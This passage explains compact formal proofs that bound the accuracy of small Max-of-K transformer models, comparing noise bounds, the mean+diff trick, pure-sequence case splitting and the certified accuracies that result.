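Call the noise term *M*. The difference between entries *i* and *j* of a row is that row's entry in *M* times a vector with 1 in place *i*, −1 in place *j* and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, and *M* can stretch it by at most the operator norm. No entry of the result can exceed the result's length, so

row difference of *M* ≤ √2 × operator norm of *M*.

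The operator norm of the noise term is just under 7.6, which gives a bound of 10.7. A proof can compute this norm from the factors in about *vd*² operations, without forming the full table.

The bound is almost six times too high, for the same reasons as in the interference example. Here the proof needs only the 2,016 vectors that compare two tokens, and the length of the output is spread over 64 query tokens.

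The operator norm of a product never exceeds the product of the operator norms, so a proof can also bound each factor separately. The factors' norms are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to roughly 30, and the bound is 43. Bounding them separately has no advantage here, because decomposing the factors takes about as much computation as finding the norm of the product.

To get below *vd*², the researchers had to stop computing singular values. The best substitute they knew of that takes less computation to verify in every case is the Frobenius norm, which can be computed in a single pass over a matrix's entries. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. The Frobenius norm of the noise term itself is about 12, which gives a bound of 17. The norms of its four factors are slightly over 10, 4, 4 and 10. Their product is 1,932,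 which gives a bound of 2,732, almost 1,500 times the true value.

### The row-difference inequality

The bound that worked best starts from the row difference directly. Let *A* and *B* be any two matrices that can be multiplied, and let *D*_k be the largest gap between two entries in row *k* of *B*. For any row *r* and any two columns *i* and *j*,

(*AB*)_ri − (*AB*)_rj = Σ_k *A*_rk (*B*_ki − *B*_kj) ≤ Σ_k |*A*_rk| *D*_k.

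The equality is the definition of matrix multiplication. The inequality holds term by term. If *A*_rk is positive, the term is largest when *B*_ki − *B*_kj is the largest gap in row *k* of *B*. If *A*_rk is negative, the term is largest when *i* and *j* are exchanged, which makes the difference as negative as possible. Taking the maximum over all rows *r* completes the proof.

All the looseness comes from the inequality. The left side uses the same pair of columns for every *k*, and its terms have mixed signs, so many of them cancel. The right side uses the worst pair for each *k* separately and counts every term as positive. For example, let *A* be the single row (1, 1), and let *B* have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 3). Their product is (3, 3), so the difference between its entries is zero. The inequality gives 3 + 3 = 6, because it subtracts the second column from the first in the first term,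 and the first column from the second in the second term.

Finding every *D*_k takes one pass over *B*, and computing the weighted sums takes one pass over *A*. For an *n* × *m* matrix times an *m* × *p* matrix, this reduces the number of operations from about *nmp* to *nm* + *mp*.

The noise term has four factors, so a proof can multiply neighbouring factors together until two matrices are left, and then apply the inequality once. No grouping requires a 64 × 64 table, and each takes about *vd*² operations. The best grouping gives a bound of 7.94, lower than the 10.7 from the exact operator norm. Removing the two strongest patterns from all four matrices, instead of only from the embeddings, lowers the bound to 5.67. (The remainder here differs slightly from the one that 1.85 refers to.) Subtracting averages first, which helps elsewhere in the proof, makes almost no difference here, because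 removing the strongest patterns removes what the rows have in common anyway.

Gross and colleagues also take the result to mean that, in this model, any two tokens overlap about equally with any one coordinate of the internal vector once the two strongest patterns are removed. This keeps the *D*_k small. They could not find a comparable fact about how the query-side embeddings, *Q*, and *K* combine, which would have let them skip the partial products too.

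Without such a fact, a proof can apply the inequality again at every multiplication. It computes *D*_k for the last matrix, then multiplies the list of 32 gaps by each earlier matrix in turn, with that matrix's entries replaced by their absolute values. This takes about 4,000 multiplications and never multiplies two matrices together. The resulting bound is 97.

### Why the factor-by-factor bounds compound

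All three methods give far worse bounds when applied to the separate factors than to the product, because each multiplication adds another worst-case alignment assumption and the errors multiply.

Multiplying operator norms assumes the worst case about directions, since the norm of *AB* equals the product of the norms only if *B*'s longest output points in the direction that *A* stretches most. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) makes this point about the layers of a network, where the product of the layers' norms bounds how much a change in the input can alter the output. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), this product is arguably the most popular such bound for large networks because it is easy to compute, though it can be far too conservative. The crosscoder proofs in *Interactions between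 crosscoder features* also multiply an error by a constant of this kind at each layer.

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimated how much the product of norms overestimates the true limit. They considered layers that each have one dominant direction, with an activation function between consecutive layers. If the dominant directions are random, each activation layer reduces the true limit by a factor of about π, so with five linear layers the product of norms is about 100 times too high. They proposed a tighter bound that accounts for the alignment of successive layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), which reviews that bound, cautions that the directions in real networks are not independent from layer to layer.

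The attention noise differs because peeling has already removed its dominant directions. A matrix that resembles noise stretches many directions by nearly its maximum, so the output of one factor always has a large component that the next factor stretches strongly. The product of the four operator norms is therefore only about four times too high, or about 1.6 times for each of the three multiplications. Checking whether the top directions align would probably not improve the bound much.

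The Frobenius norm gives a loose bound on the same matrices because they stretch many directions. A 32 × 32 matrix of independent normal entries has a Frobenius norm about 2.8 times its operator norm, and the ratio for the leftovers of *Q* and *K* is 2.9. One such overestimate would be tolerable, but over four factors they multiply to 64, which is the ratio of 1,932 to 30.

The row-difference inequality loosens the bound at each multiplication because it does not account for cancellation between terms. The sum of 32 normally distributed terms with random signs is typically about √32 times the size of one term, while the sum of their absolute values is about 0.8 × 32 times that size. The ratio is about 4.5. The increase from 5.67 to 97 is a factor of 17 over two more applications of the inequality, or about 4.1 for each. The estimated ratio grows with the square root of the number of dimensions,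 so each multiplication in a model with 4,000 dimensions would loosen the bound by a factor of about 50.

In their conference slides on the paper, Gross and colleagues list suppressing this exponential growth over the layers of a deeper network as an open problem. In the paper, they speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up. If so, interpretability could not supply the missing fact. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, the slides for an earlier seminar, Gross put "How???" next to the figure of 1.85 and asked whether anyone even wants an explanation of the noise.

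### From score errors to token gaps

Dividing each bound by 7 converts it into tokens. If the result is 1.5, noise of that size could reverse the order of two neighbouring tokens but not of two tokens that are two apart. A proof that relies on this bound therefore needs a gap of at least two between the maximum and any smaller token to guarantee that the maximum gets more attention.

The fraction of the 64⁴ sequences with a large enough gap, meaning that every token is either equal to the maximum or at least *g* below it, is almost exactly ((65 − *g*)/64)⁴. For *g* = 2 this is 93.9 percent. The last two columns of the table use this formula for each bound.

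| Bound on the noise | Cost grows as | Row difference | In tokens | Sequences with a large enough gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | *v*²*d* | 1.85 | 0.3 | 100% |
| Row-difference inequality, partial products | *vd*² | 5.67 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Operator norm of the product | *vd*² | 10.7 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Frobenius norm of the product | *vd*² | 17 | 2.4 | 88% |
| Operator norms of the factors | *vd*² | 43 | 6.1 | 67% |
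| Row-difference inequality, recursive | *vd* | 97 | 14 | 40% |
| Frobenius norms of the factors | *vd* | 2,732 | 391 | 0.0004% |

The last bound is equivalent to a gap of 391 tokens, but the vocabulary has only 64. No two tokens are far enough apart, so the only sequences left are the 64 that repeat one token four times. The recursive inequality's compute grows at the same rate, but it keeps 40 percent of the sequences.

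These percentages are close to the most a proof can certify with each bound. It is often not enough for the maximum to get more attention than any other single position, because three copies of the runner-up can outweigh one copy of the maximum. The direct path and the imperfect copying also reduce the lead. However, a proof can compute a separate noise bound for each query token, and the table shows only the worst one.

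### What the bounds do to certified accuracy

Gross and colleagues ran complete proofs with these methods on all 151 models. The proofs in the next table all divide the inputs the same way and differ in how they handle the attention noise and the direct path. The accuracies are averages.

| Attention noise | Direct path | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied out | Multiplied out | 0.702 |
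| Best bound at cost *vd*² | Multiplied out | 0.675 |
| Recursive inequality, cost *vd* | Multiplied out | 0.316 |
| Multiplied out | Row-difference inequality, cost *vd* | 0.633 |
| Best bound at cost *vd*² | Row-difference inequality, cost *vd* | 0.610 |
| Recursive inequality, cost *vd* | Row-difference inequality, cost *vd* | 0.283 |

The first proof's bound is far below the true accuracy of 0.9992, even though it uses the exact attention noise, because it takes worst cases separately over other parts of the computation. Replacing the exact noise with the best bound computable in *vd*² time lowers the result by less than 3 percentage points. Restricting the proof to a single pass over each matrix lowers it by another 36 points.

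The token arithmetic accounts for these drops fairly well. A proof that succeeded on exactly the sequences with a gap of at least 6.4 would certify an accuracy of 0.702. An accuracy of 0.675 corresponds to a gap of 7.0, and 0.316 to a gap of 17.0. So the bound with complexity *vd*² raises the required gap by about 0.6 tokens, compared with the 0.55 predicted from the difference between 5.67 and 1.85. The recursive bound raises it by 10.6 tokens, compared with a prediction of 13.6. Part of that discrepancy probably arises because each query token has its own bound, and most of these will be below 97. The comparison also uses one model's noise but the average accuracy of 151 models.

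The penalty is smaller for longer inputs. With ten tokens per sequence, the recursive bound lowers the certified accuracy from 0.674 to 0.392, and with twenty, from 0.561 to 0.322. The same conversion, with the exponent changed to the sequence length, puts these drops at about 3.2 and 1.7 tokens, compared with 10.6 for four-token sequences. A model that has to find the maximum among twenty tokens needs sharper attention, so each token of gap may make a larger difference in the scores, and the same noise would then be equivalent to fewer tokens. Smaller leftover noise would have the same effect, and the accuracies alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

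The paper also lists a version of the proof that uses only singular values for the attention noise, and its average accuracy is 0.284 instead of 0.675. Most of this 39-point drop probably has a cause other than the loss of the row-difference inequality. An accuracy of 0.284 corresponds to a gap of 18.3, over 11 tokens worse than the gap at 0.675. The operator norm bound cannot account for that much, because with only the first pattern removed, the remaining operator norm averages about 13, which makes the bound about 18.5, or 2.6 tokens.

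A better comparison is with a proof that multiplies everything out but omits the averaging trick. That proof certifies 0.349. The drop from 0.349 to 0.284 corresponds to a loss of 2.5 tokens, almost exactly the loss predicted from the operator norm, so the singular-value version probably omits the trick as well. A line that Gross and colleagues fitted to their results also suggests this, since it gives the singular-value method a tightness of about 0.56 for a model with typical singular values. If the singular-value version does omit the trick, the row-difference inequality gains about 11 points over singular values, which is still a substantial improvement.

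None of this shortens the proof for a model this small. The researchers estimate about 2²¹ floating-point operations for the proof that multiplies everything out and about 2²² for the one certifying 0.675. The recursive version also needs about 2²¹. Its slower growth in operation count would matter only with larger vocabularies.

Even then, the OV circuit would account for most of the computation. All these proofs still multiply out EVOU, which takes on the order of *v*²*d* operations, and Gross and colleagues could not see how to apply the row-difference inequality to it. The method suits a table that is a simple pattern plus a small remainder. Copying 64 different tokens is not such a simple pattern, and subtracting a few components from EVOU would remove only part of the mechanism the proof depends on.

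### The proof that certifies 57 sequences

Using only singular values for the direct path reduces the certified accuracy to 0.00000338, whether or not the proof also saves computation on the attention noise.

Direct-path noise is added straight to the logits, so it must stay smaller than the lead that copying gives the right answer. Entries of the direct-path table EU have an average size of 2.54, so its Frobenius norm is at least 64 × 2.54, or about 163. The table has rank at most 32, so its operator norm is at least 163/√32, or about 29. A bound of √2 times the operator norm of the whole table is therefore at least 41. Copying puts the right logit only 21.68 above the average wrong one, and its lead over the closest competitor is smaller. A bound of 41 exceeds that lead on practically every input, even though the actual entries are too small to matter.

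The accuracy is still not exactly zero. Multiplied by 64⁴, it comes to 56.7 sequences, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across models. These are almost certainly among the 64 sequences of four identical tokens. The attention weights are irrelevant for these sequences, because they add up to 1 and every position contributes the same thing. The published algorithm handles this case in a separate branch, which adds the exact direct-path entries for the repeated token instead of a bound on them. Only the copying can still fail, and it does so for about the seven smallest tokens, which leaves 57 sequences.

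Results for other model sizes are consistent with this explanation. With a vocabulary of 64, the corresponding proofs certify about 52 sequences for inputs of five tokens and 33 for inputs of ten. With a vocabulary of 128, they certify 64 for inputs of ten tokens. The count never exceeds the vocabulary size, as expected if each token can contribute only one sequence. It probably falls with longer inputs because small maxima are rarer in training. Fewer than one in a thousand random sequences of ten tokens has a maximum of 30 or less, so a model could fail to copy the 31 smallest tokens and lose almost no accuracy.

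## Taking the worst case separately over each part of the input

Even the Max-of-K proof that multiplies out every table certifies an average accuracy of only 0.702. Each table depends on a different pair of tokens, and checking every combination of tokens would take too long. The proof therefore finds the worst case in each table separately and adds them up, even if no single input produces them all.

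### One variable with two values

Suppose a proof needs a lower limit on *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*), where each variable has *n* possible values. Checking every combination takes *n*³ additions. Two separate minima take only about 2*n*² steps, which for *n* = 64 means 8,192 instead of 262,144:

min [*f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*)] ≥ min *f*(*x*, *y*) + min *g*(*y*, *z*).

This bound always holds, because neither term can fall below its own minimum. But it can be very loose, because *f* and *g* may reach their minima at different values of *y*, while a real input has only one *y*. In this example, *x* is either a or b, and *z* is either c or d.

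| | *y* = 1 | *y* = 2 | *y* = 3 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(a, *y*) | −10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| *f*(b, *y*) | −9 | −1 | 11 | −9 |
| *g*(*y*, c) | 14 | 5 | −6 | −6 |
| *g*(*y*, d) | 15 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Smallest sum for this *y* | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The twelve possible sums all lie between 3 and 6. The separate minima are −10, at *y* = 1, and −6, at *y* = 3, which add up to −16. If the sum were the right answer's lead over a wrong one, the model would be right every time, but a proof using the −16 bound could not certify any of its answers.

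A proof can find the overall minimum exactly by adding the smallest *f* to the smallest *g* for each *y*, as in the last row of the table, and keeping the lowest total. This gives exactly 3 for about the same work as the separate minima. But the Max-of-K proofs count sequences, so they need a separate answer for each pair of *x* and *z*, and computing the minimum over *y* for every pair takes *n*³ steps again. With separate minima, the proof computes one number for each *x* and one for each *z*, then adds two numbers per pair.

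### Separate worst cases in the Max-of-K proofs

In those proofs, *x* is the query token, *z* is the maximum, and *y* is a wrong answer competing with it. Copying gives *z* a lead over *y*, and the direct path changes that lead by the difference between the entries for *z* and *y* in row *x* of EU.

Gross and colleagues' algorithm for their shorter proofs takes the smallest copying lead over any competitor. It then subtracts the difference between the largest and smallest entries in the query token's row of EU, whichever outputs those entries belong to. It subtracts this full difference even if the direct path disfavours the competitor that copying barely beats.

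The paper's main text describes a variant that drops the query token. For each output, it takes the largest direct-path entry over all query tokens and adds it to the copying scores of each maximum. The query token that gives this largest entry may be larger than the maximum, in which case the two cannot occur in the same input.

The proofs also treat attention separately from the values copied, so one token can determine the attention and another the copying. A token below the maximum does harm by drawing attention away and by adding to wrong logits when the model copies it. In the model the researchers examined most closely, the gap between the largest and smallest logit in a row of EVOU averages 43 but ranges from about 32 to 72 across tokens. The token that draws the most attention is usually the largest one allowed, and the proof combines its attention with the most harmful row of any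 allowed token.

The proof also ignores that the query token is itself one of the attended tokens. Its worst case can therefore combine a query token, a token that draws attention and a token that does damage when copied, even if no four-token sequence could produce that combination. For the small effects of position, the proof assumes that all the attention goes to the worst position.

If a proof lets the attention weights take any values, regardless of the attention scores, the worst case puts all the attention on a wrong token, and the certified accuracy is 0 percent. The proofs therefore keep the weights tied to the scores. They also count only sequences whose other tokens are far enough below the maximum, which keeps the loss from taking a separate worst case over copied values tolerable. A token three below the maximum gets about 1/39 of the maximum's attention. At that weight, an average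 row of EVOU does at most 1.1 logits of damage and the worst row 1.9, so assuming the worst row adds less than one logit of damage per copy.

### Subtracting what the rows share

In the example, the two rows of *f* are nearly the same. Both increase steeply with *y*, and *g* decreases almost as steeply, so the trends nearly cancel when *f* and *g* are added at the same *y*. Taking the minima separately loses this cancellation. A proof can keep it by moving the shared trend from *f* to *g* before taking the minima.

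Let *h*(*y*) be the average of *f*(*x*, *y*) over all *x*. Since *f* = *h* + (*f* − *h*), for any *x* and *z*,

min over *y* of [*f* + *g*] ≥ min over *y* of [*h* + *g*] + min over *y* of [*f* − *h*].

Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick. The right side still takes two separate minima, but the second is now over *f* − *h*, which hardly varies. The averages *h* here are −9.5, −0.5 and 10.5. The smallest value of *h* + *g* is 4.5 for c and 3.5 for d, and *f* − *h* is never below −0.5. The bound is therefore 4 for both pairs with c and 3 for both pairs with d. It is exact for every pair except a with d, where the true minimum is 4.

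The inequality holds for any function *h* of *y*, not just an average, because the proof adds *h* in one place and subtracts it in the other. Setting *h* to zero gives the separate minima again. If *f* is a matrix, its strongest singular pattern is another natural choice. Splitting the model's tables into token and position parts uses the same trick, with the average position vector as the summary.

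The error is at most twice the largest absolute value of the leftover, *ε* = *f* − *h*. For fixed *x* and *z*, let *A* be the smallest value of *h* + *g*, reached at some *y**. The true minimum is at most the sum at *y**, which is *A* + *ε*(*x*, *y**), so it is at most *A* plus the largest *ε* in row *x*. The bound is *A* plus the smallest *ε* in that row. The two therefore differ by at most the row difference of *ε*, which is at most 2 max |*ε*|. In the example this limit is 1, and the error for the pair a, d equals it. With *h* = 0, the limit is the row difference of *f*, which is 20, and the separate minima for a and c give an error of exactly 20.

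The trick makes the bound worse when individual rows are far from the average. Suppose *g* is always zero, *y* has two values, and *f* has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 10). Separate minima give the correct answer, zero, for both rows. The average is (0, 5), so the leftover of the first row is (0, −5), and the bound for that row drops to −5. Both bounds are valid, so a proof can compute both and keep the larger one.

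The midpoint between the largest and smallest *f*(*x*, *y*) minimises the worst leftover, but it isn't necessarily the best summary. If one query token in 64 behaves differently from the others, the average leaves nearly all the error on that token, while the midpoint gives every token half of it. A proof that counts sequences can still give a useful bound if it fails on one query token, so the average may suit it better.

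Researchers who verify networks use a similar technique. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) divides the constraints that describe a network into groups, gives each group its own copy of any variable it shares, and uses multipliers to push the copies toward equality. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) starts from the same step, replacing each intermediate value with a pair of copies that must be equal, and then relaxes the problem. In these terms, taking separate minima lets two copies of *y* differ without penalty, while the summary *h* acts as a penalty on the difference because it cancels only when the copies are equal.

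This suggests searching for the best *h* instead of taking the average. The search wouldn't count toward the length of the proof, which would only need to include the 64 numbers found. In the 2024 seminar slides, Gross listed Lagrange multipliers among his ideas for handling noise. So far people have written these proofs by hand, including choosing the summaries, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the difficulty of writing such proofs as the key bottleneck for larger models.

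### The gain in certified accuracy

The Max-of-K algorithm averages two quantities over query tokens: the direct-path score of each output and the attention that the maximum receives. For each maximum, the proof uses these averages to find the worst-case competitor. For each query token, it then subtracts a bound on how far that token's direct path and attention differ from the averages. No step goes through all combinations of three tokens, so the computation grows at the same rate as before.

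The table gives average certified accuracies with every matrix multiplied out. In each row, the two proofs need the same number of floating-point operations when rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Tokens per sequence | Vocabulary | Without the trick | With the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.349 | 0.702 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.405 | 0.705 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.539 | 0.674 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.390 | 0.622 |
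| 20 | 64 | 0.486 | 0.561 |

For four tokens, the trick doubles the certified accuracy and reduces its standard deviation across models from 0.080 to 0.033. A longer proof that checks combinations of three tokens certifies an accuracy of 0.953, so the trick recovers somewhat more than half of the difference between that and the accuracy certified without the trick.

For twenty tokens, the trick adds only 7.5 points because there was less to recover. We can see this by converting accuracies into token gaps, as for the attention noise. With four tokens, the trick lowers the required gap between the maximum and any smaller token from about 16 to 6. With twenty, the required gap is only about 3.3 even without the trick, which lowers it to 2.8. The certified accuracy is still low because a random sequence of twenty tokens often has another token just below its maximum.

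The size of the gain depends on the rest of the proof. Gross and colleagues first announced the results in June 2024, reporting 0.832 with the trick and 0.758 without it for four tokens, a difference of only 7 points. The figures in the table come from the revised paper, last updated in December 2024.

### What a successful summary reveals

Summarizing the rows tightens the bound only if they have something in common, so a tighter bound is evidence about the model. Gross and colleagues found that replacing every row of EU with the average row has little effect on the bound. They concluded that the direct path varies little with the query token.

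A plot of EU shows that the direct path favours larger numbers whatever the query token, probably because larger numbers are more often the maximum in training. It also weakly favours the query token itself, and an average over query tokens can't capture this tendency. When the maximum is 60, the bias towards larger numbers helps it against most competitors, but without the trick, the proof counts the full size of this bias against the right answer.

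The 35-point gain doesn't measure the effect of the direct path alone, because switching the trick off removes the attention average as well.

The researchers also suggest running many proof strategies on a model and seeing which gives the tightest bound. Some of their strategies bound the direct path without multiplying out its two matrices. If subtracting an average or a leading singular pattern tightens that bound, the token embeddings share a strong component that the output matrix *U* does not filter out. If subtracting averages tightens the bound on the attention noise, some common structure remains even after the strongest patterns are removed.

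This method tests for whatever structure the chosen summary can express, and someone still has to think of that summary. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the model. For instance, the bias towards larger numbers is visible in an ordinary plot of the table.

### Combining the trick with the row-difference bound

The row-difference inequality from the last section loses cancellation in a similar way, because it chooses the worst pair of columns separately for each term of a matrix product. Subtracting a summary helps here too. Let *A* and *B* be the two matrices, *D*_k the largest gap between two entries in row *k* of *B*, and *H*_k the average of column *k* of *A*. Writing each entry *A*_rk as *H*_k + (*A*_rk − *H*_k) gives

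row difference of *AB* ≤ max over *i*, *j* of Σ_k *H*_k (*B*_ki − *B*_kj) + max over *r* of Σ_k |*A*_rk − *H*_k| *D*_k.

The first term is the row difference of a single vector times *B*. The proof computes it exactly, with one pass over *B*, which preserves all the cancellation in the average row. The proof applies the row-difference inequality only to the leftovers. The amount of computation still grows with the sizes of *A* and *B* separately.

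For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.8), and let *B* have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 3). The rows of the product are (3, 3) and (3.6, 2.4), so its true row difference is 1.2. The plain inequality gives a bound of 6. The average row of *A* is (1.1, 0.9), which *B* turns into (3.3, 2.7), with a difference of 0.6. The leftover entries have size 0.1 and contribute 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. The combined bound is therefore 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which equals the true row difference.

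The combination made almost no difference to the bounds on the attention noise, because removing the strongest patterns had already removed most of what the rows share. The bound of 7.94 worsened slightly to 8.05, and the bound of 5.67 improved to 5.66.

The mean of the noise matrix's 64 rows is a vector of length 0.025. A matrix with this vector in all 64 rows would have a Frobenius norm of √64 × 0.025 = 0.2, compared with about 12 for the noise itself.

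## Splitting the inputs into cases

The brute-force proof splits the inputs as finely as possible, treating each of the 64⁴ (16,777,216) four-token sequences as its own case. The argument *Q* takes one line, since the bound equals the true accuracy by definition. Gross and colleagues estimate that the proof takes about 2⁴⁷ floating-point operations. Gross said in the AXRP interview that it runs in a minute or a minute and a half.

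A shorter proof has to cover many sequences with one check, so it needs an argument that the check holds for all of them. In the same interview, Gross described choosing the proof's length first. If the computation may grow with the cube of the vocabulary size, the cases can depend on three tokens, and he looked for the three that captured the most variation. These could differ between parts of a proof. One part might split by the query token, the maximum and the largest other token, while another might replace the largest other token with the competing output. The maximum is always one of the three, because the order of the numbers is not built into the model.

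### From mixed sequences to pure ones

The cubic proof rests on a fact about softmax attention. Fix the maximum, the query token and one wrong answer. For each token *t*, let *v*_t be the amount by which copying *t* favours the wrong answer over the right one, and let *w*_t be the exponential of its attention score. The attention head's total push towards the wrong answer is

push = Σ *w*_t *v*_t / Σ *w*_t,

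where both sums run over the positions in the sequence. The model answers correctly if, for every wrong answer, this push plus the direct path's contribution is negative.

The push is a weighted average, so the simplest bound on it is its largest term. As the last section explained, that bound assumes all the attention goes to a wrong token, and it certifies nothing. Treating the token with the largest *v*_t as the worst case doesn't work either, because a token that does less damage when copied can be worse overall if it draws more attention away from the maximum. The proof therefore has to consider each token's attention and value together.

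Suppose two positions hold different tokens, *x* and *y*. Compare this sequence with two altered versions, one with *x* in both positions and one with *y* in both. Write each push as a fraction *N*/*D*, where *N* is the sum of the *w*_t *v*_t and *D* is the sum of the *w*_t. Ignoring position effects for the moment,

2*N*_xy = *N*_xx + *N*_yy and 2*D*_xy = *D*_xx + *D*_yy.

The push of the mixed sequence is therefore a weighted average of the other two pushes, with weights *D*_xx and *D*_yy, so it lies between them. Position effects make the weights unequal but don't change this conclusion. Gross and colleagues prove this with a longer calculation, which shows that the two alterations never move the push in the same direction.

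For example, in the sequence 12, 50, 48, 20, with the average attention slope and copying strength, attention gives 50 a lead of about 18.3 over the wrong answer 48. The lead falls to 15.4 if a second 48 replaces the 12, and rises to 21.7 if a second 12 replaces the 48. A proof that has checked the sequence with two 48s and the one with two 12s does not need to check the original sequence.

The same step lets us skip sequences that mix different remaining tokens. Suppose a sequence is the worst among those with a given maximum and query token and with remaining tokens drawn from some set. If it contains both *x* and *y*, its push is an average of two others. Neither can be larger, so both must equal it. We can therefore change the remaining tokens to *x* one at a time, and the sequence stays a worst case throughout.

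Gross and colleagues call the result a pure sequence. It has at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the query token and one other, which may appear several times. The maximum is treated separately because it determines the right answer, and the query token because it sets all the attention scores, so changing it would change every *w*_t.

The order of the tokens still matters a little, since the model attends slightly more to some positions than to others. In the worst order, identical tokens are next to each other when the positions are ranked by attention. If a copy of the maximum sat between two copies of the third token in this ranking, swapping it with the copy above and with the copy below would change the push in opposite directions, so one of the swaps would make the sequence worse. This leaves only two orders to check for each choice of tokens, instead of up to 92,378 for a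 pure sequence of 20 tokens.

All of this reasoning is part of *Q*. The researchers did the optimisation by hand in the theorem, whereas an ordinary optimiser searches for the worst input while it runs. *C* therefore only has to substitute a model's weights into a list of possible worst cases. The researchers expect the theorems to carry over to other tasks in which a model retrieves one element of its input.

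### Counting the sequences a check covers

A pure case consists of a maximum, a query token, a third token and a number of copies. Four-token inputs have 178,816 such cases, about one for every 94 sequences, so merging sequences explains only a small part of the reduction in computation. Most of it comes from checking each case with fewer operations. The proof multiplies out the model's five tables once and then looks up entries, so each case takes roughly 200 operations, or about 2²⁵ in total.

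Brute force runs the whole model on every sequence. The estimate of 2⁴⁷ is about 8 million operations per sequence, which seems high. Passing four tokens through a network with 8,320 weights should take fewer than 100,000 operations, so an efficient brute-force run might need closer to 2⁴⁰ in total. The cubic proof would still be more than 30,000 times shorter.

The proof converts successful checks into a count of sequences. It does this separately for each choice of the maximum, the query token and the number *c* of other positions that hold a token smaller than the maximum. If *n* different third tokens pass the check with *c* copies, the averaging argument covers every mixture of those *n* tokens. The proof then adds *n*^*c* sequences for each way of choosing the *c* positions.

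Suppose the maximum is 50, the query token is 20, and *c* is 2. If 48 of the 50 smaller tokens pass, the proof certifies 3 × 48² = 6,912 of the 7,500 sequences of this type. It counts the other 588 as failures because each contains a token that failed when doubled, although the model may get most of them right.

The cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of 0.9531 across the 151 models, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. Rejected mixtures account for some of the missing 4.6 points, and a shortcut in the check accounts for more. To keep the running time cubic, the published algorithm finds the worst case separately for the direct path and for each attended token, then adds these together, even though they may involve different wrong answers. Most of the sequences that the proof fails to certify probably contain the number just below their maximum. Such sequences make up 6.1 percent of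 the total.

### Grouping tokens by their distance from the maximum

Making the cases depend on only two tokens reduces the growth from the cube of the vocabulary size to the square. Gross and colleagues defined each case by the maximum token, the query token, and the number of positions that hold a token smaller than the maximum, which leaves about 6,300 cases.

In place of the third token, the proof uses the group of all tokens at least *g* below the maximum. It assumes the most attention any token in the group can receive and the most damage any of them can do when copied, then checks whether the model still gives the right answer. If so, the proof counts as correct all sequences whose other tokens are all in the group. It treats sequences with a non-maximum token less than *g* below the maximum as failures.

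The gap *g* can differ from case to case. A wider gap makes the check easier to pass because it excludes the tokens that compete most for attention, but it leaves more sequences uncounted. In the model the researchers examined most closely, the gaps are typically between 1 and 5.

Finding good gaps can be slow. The obvious method takes longer than brute force, though the researchers think it would be easy to speed up. This search doesn't count towards the length of the proof, which only has to store the table of gaps and check each entry. The theorem holds for any table, so a badly chosen gap can weaken the bound but can't make it false. If an entry is too small, its check fails and the case adds nothing to the bound, and if an entry is larger than necessary, the proof leaves out some sequences it could have counted.

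A proof about accuracy can count the sequences inside the gaps as failures because no sequence can score below zero. Log-loss, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability, can be arbitrarily large, so a proof about log-loss would need a separate bound for those sequences. The grouping also suits inputs that are all equally likely. Under another distribution, the bound will be poor if most of the likely inputs fall inside the gaps.

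With every table multiplied out, the gap-based proof certifies an average accuracy of 0.702 and takes about 2²¹ operations. This is 25 points less accuracy than the cubic proof certifies, but the proof is 16 times shorter. The saving is modest because, by a rough count, multiplying out the tables takes about half of the 2²¹ operations, however coarse the cases are. The saving grows with the vocabulary: for ten-token inputs, the gap-based proof is about 32 times shorter than the cubic one with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, and about 128 times shorter with 128.

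Only a small part of the lost accuracy seems to come from the grouping itself. Gross and colleagues report that relying on the gaps leaves about 6.9 percent of sequences uncovered in their main model, slightly more than a uniform gap of 2 would. But a complete proof for the same model that uses a bound on the attention noise instead of the exact values certifies only 78.4 percent. The 6.9 percent therefore probably refers to ideal gaps, chosen by whether the model answers correctly. The check in the proof combines worst cases that no single input produces, so it requires wider gaps than the model needs to answer correctly.

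The researchers also sketch, but have not implemented, a way to recover some of the discarded sequences. It would bound the damage from tokens inside the gap separately from the damage from tokens outside it. Its tables are indexed by pairs of tokens, so the computation would still grow with the square of the vocabulary size.

### Multiplying out a table is also a case analysis

The same choice between one bound and many arises for each noise term. The attention noise depends on two tokens, the query and the attended token, so it has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cases however long the input is. Multiplying out the noise matrix computes the noise in all of them. This gives the exact row difference of 1.85, while the best bound that takes less computation gives 5.67. The computation needed for the exact value grows as *v*²*d* (the vocabulary size squared, times the width).

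The methods that need less computation split the same 4,096 cases more coarsely. The operator norm bounds them all with one number, and the row-difference inequality gives a separate bound for each of the 64 query tokens.

This also explains why breaking the model into paths helps. A proof that treats the model as a black box has to check all 16.8 million four-token inputs. The model's five tables have 12,800 entries in total, and each table depends on at most two variables. Softmax is the only step that combines all the tokens, and it is the only reason the proof needs the argument about pure sequences.

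For the attention scores and the direct path, Gross and colleagues were able to replace the 4,096 cases with bounds that take less compute, but they never managed this for the OV circuit.

To control noise, the proof only has to show that all the entries are small, which it can do with a single number. To prove that the model copies correctly, it has to show that one entry in each row, in a different position each time, is larger than the other 63. That takes 4,032 separate comparisons. The tighter bounds on superposed features also needed this level of detail, because they used every pairwise inner product.

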